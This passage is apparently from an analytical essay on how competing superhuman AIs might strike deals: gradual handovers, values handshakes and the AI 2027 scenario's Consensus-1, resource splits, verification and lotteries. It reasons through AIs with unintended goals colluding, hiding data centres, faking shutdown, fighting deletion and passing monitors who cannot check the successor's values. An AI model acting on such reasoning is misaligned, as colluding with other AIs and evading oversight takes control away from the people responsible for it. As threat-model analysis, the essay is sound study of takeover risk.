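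Building in a monitored place prevents secret changes to the hardware or code, but it doesn't help a member that can't understand the design the other is building.

The gradual transfer is meant to make cheating less attractive as it proceeds. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional account of how advanced AI might develop, includes a handover of this kind. One of its notes considers a side that defects when the replacement is 30% complete. The defector must fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, as well as all of its opponent's infrastructure. If each side started with 100 units of hardware, the defector would have 70 against 130.

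The protection is weaker when the members are unequal. Suppose one starts with 150 units and the other with 50, and whoever has more hardware wins. When the transfer is 30% complete, the stronger member still has 105 units against 95 held by the weaker member and the successor together, so it could defect and win. It loses this advantage only when the transfer is a third complete. The weaker member should therefore insist that the stronger one hand over its first 50 units before the weaker one hands over anything. After that, neither can win by defecting, as long as the successor sides against whoever breaks the deal.

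Another participant in the forum worried that one AI might pretend to shut down at the end. This matters less if the originals have already given up their resources, although either might have hidden some. *AI 2027* answers that once the new AI runs most of each side's infrastructure, it will use that infrastructure to search for hidden data centres. Giving up resources would also leave a member that has lost a bet unable to force a new deal. But a member that the successor treats unfairly would be just as powerless, because it has given up its outside option.

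### Values handshakes

A values handshake is an agreement between AIs to merge into a successor that shares both their values. In the standard example, one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into thumbtacks. If they agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war and the second a 40% chance, they can build a successor that wants a 60–40 mix. They then avoid the losses of a war, can use each material for whatever it suits best without having to trade, and can present a united front to any third party.

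Weighting the two AIs' utilities 60:40 doesn't necessarily produce a 60–40 mix. Unequal weights can give one side everything, as in the example of dividing a dollar, so all the material could become paperclips. The material would be divided 60–40 if each AI's utility were the logarithm of its output. Otherwise, the AIs might have to write the division into the agreement.

In *AI 2027*'s "race" ending, an American and a Chinese AI, both with goals their developers never intended, make a deal to design a successor called Consensus-1. Its goals are a compromise between the two AIs' own, although officially it will want both countries to flourish. International monitors watch the replacement of the old AIs, but they can confirm only that the new one is running, not what it values.

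AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a deal in which three AIs divide resources instead, splitting the universe beyond Earth. Deep-2 gets 50%, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 manages the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. They design an AI, again called Consensus-1, to enforce the split. Deep-2 and Agent-4 would probably lose a war, but they get a larger share than their strength would justify because Elara-3 is more averse to conflict and risk.

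Dividing resources requires less of the successor. It has to measure what each member uses and stop any member from taking more than its share, but it doesn't have to know what they value. Each member's share goes entirely toward that member's goal, like the resources allotted to separate jobs on a shared cluster. But the members remain separate agents with their own resources, so enforcement can never stop. They also have to trade if a resource in one member's share would be more useful to another.

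The 2026 scenario also shows how disruptive the transition might be. The enforcer must run on most of the world's AI chips, and producing enough chips that can run nothing else takes nearly a year. For the first few months, the parties shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips. Tamper-resistant devices then let auditors confirm that servers aren't training AI, and the data centres gradually come back online. Even at the end, the AIs are not entirely sure they have built the agreement into Consensus-1's goals.

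The scenarios illustrate how such deals might work, but they are not evidence that the deals would succeed. The second scenario's author acknowledges taking the idea of Consensus-1 from the first, so the two are not independent. He also considers it plausible that the treaty would collapse, and says he had it hold largely because that version was easier to model.

Earlier in the second scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2's predecessor cooperate without a successor. Hundreds of thousands of copies of both AIs run throughout one company's operations, and neither AI is strong enough to seize power alone. This arrangement takes fewer resources than building an enforcer, but it lasts only while each needs the other.

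### Whether a weaker member can check the work

In a response to *AI 2027*, Gatlen doubts that the two AIs could carry out such a deal. A lead of even a few months might make one AI so much more capable that the weaker one could not tell whether the stronger one was building the successor honestly. The weaker AI would then demand better terms to make up for the risk, perhaps better than the stronger one would accept. Gatlen compares this to a used-car market where buyers can't recognise the bad cars.

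A and B's payoffs show how this could happen. Suppose B would get nothing if A had secretly built the successor to serve only A. B can get 1 by walking away, so it will accept project 2's payoff of 6 only if it thinks there is at least a 1 in 6 chance that A is honest. If B puts that chance at 15%, it would need a promised payoff of about 6.7, which the frontier still allows. At 10%, it would need 10, which is more than any project gives it.

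The best reply is that the members could choose a successor design that the weaker one can check, even if this makes the successor less capable. As Dai points out, they need to check it only once, while building it. The stronger AI has a reason to accept a less capable successor if the weaker one could still seriously harm it, which Gatlen thinks is likely. But a successor simple enough to check may not be able to defend itself against the stronger AI during the handover. A third AI might also overtake both members while they check the design.

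### Whether values can be extracted and combined

Gatlen's second objection is that a model's values are spread throughout its network and may be impossible to separate from the rest. He estimates a 90.1% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values with over 99% accuracy. He describes this estimate as intuitive, so the decimal place isn't meaningful. It is also unclear what 99% accuracy would mean for values.

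Others have replied that AIs could combine their values without writing them down as formulas, by isolating the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes and building a successor that maximises a weighted average of those parts' outputs. Any AIs whose values were easy to isolate could merge and might outcompete those that couldn't. AIs that improve themselves might also adopt explicit values, because these are harder to manipulate and make coordination easier.

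These replies describe what future AIs might be like, and nobody has shown how to isolate a network's values in this way. Even if it were possible, the members would have to agree on how to compare the two networks' scores and look inside each other's networks to bargain over the weights. Members that can't do any of this could still divide their resources, because an enforcer doesn't need to know their values to protect a boundary.

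### Whether anyone can align the successor

Both kinds of deal require a successor that reliably does what its builders intended, and nobody knows how to ensure that in an AI far more intelligent than humans. *AI 2027* acknowledges that designing such a compromise is impossible today, but argues that if developers can make a superintelligence follow a specification, they can also make it follow a treaty.

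This seems right, since a treaty is a kind of specification. But in the scenario, the AI called Agent-4 works out how to align its own successor in about a month, and Gatlen gives this a 7.4% chance. He thinks an AI that wasn't sure it could align its successor would delay building one for as long as competition allowed. Such an AI would presumably be at least as reluctant to build a joint successor, which would only partly follow its goals even if everything worked.

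An AI that refuses to merge may still have to build a more capable successor to keep up with its rivals. If so, it faces the alignment problem either way, and merging might give it more time to solve it. But if AIs merge, one mistake could make every member lose everything at once.

### Drawing lots

Gatlen proposes a lottery as an alternative to conflict. Suppose Agent-5 and its weaker Chinese rival would each have some chance of winning a fight. They could instead agree to a random draw in which the loser is deleted. This would not require them to blend their values or create a new superintelligence to pursue the blended values.

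| | If they fight | If they draw lots |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-5 takes control | 40% | 80% |
| The rival takes control | 10% | 20% |
| Both are destroyed | 50% | 0% |

The draw doubles each AI's chance of taking control and keeps the ratio between them at 4:1. But if each cares only about being in control, any draw that gives Agent-5 between 40% and 90% is at least as good for both as fighting. Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would both divide the gain equally, giving Agent-5 65% and the rival 35%. The two AIs could therefore still disagree about the odds.

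A lottery also wastes any opportunity for compromise. If A and B drew lots between projects 1 and 3 with chances of 80% and 20%, their expected payoffs would be (8, 1.6). They could get (8, 4) by running project 1 a third of the time and project 2 the rest of the time. A draw for total control makes most sense when the members' goals have almost nothing in common, or when they can't build anything that would serve both.

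The main difficulty is making the loser of the draw accept deletion. An AI facing certain deletion would do better to fight, even with a 10% chance of winning. The winner can foresee this and may attack first. Gatlen asks how two AIs, with no stronger third party to enforce the result, could guarantee the deletion without giving either one the means to destroy the other before the draw.

The two AIs could try transferring their resources gradually to a neutral process before the draw. The process would then pick a winner and give it everything, leaving the loser with nothing to fight with. Its instructions would be much simpler than a blend of two AIs' values, so the weaker AI might find them easier to check. But the process would also have to stop two very capable AIs from cheating during the transfer. If that required another very capable AI, the members would again have to build one they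 could both trust.
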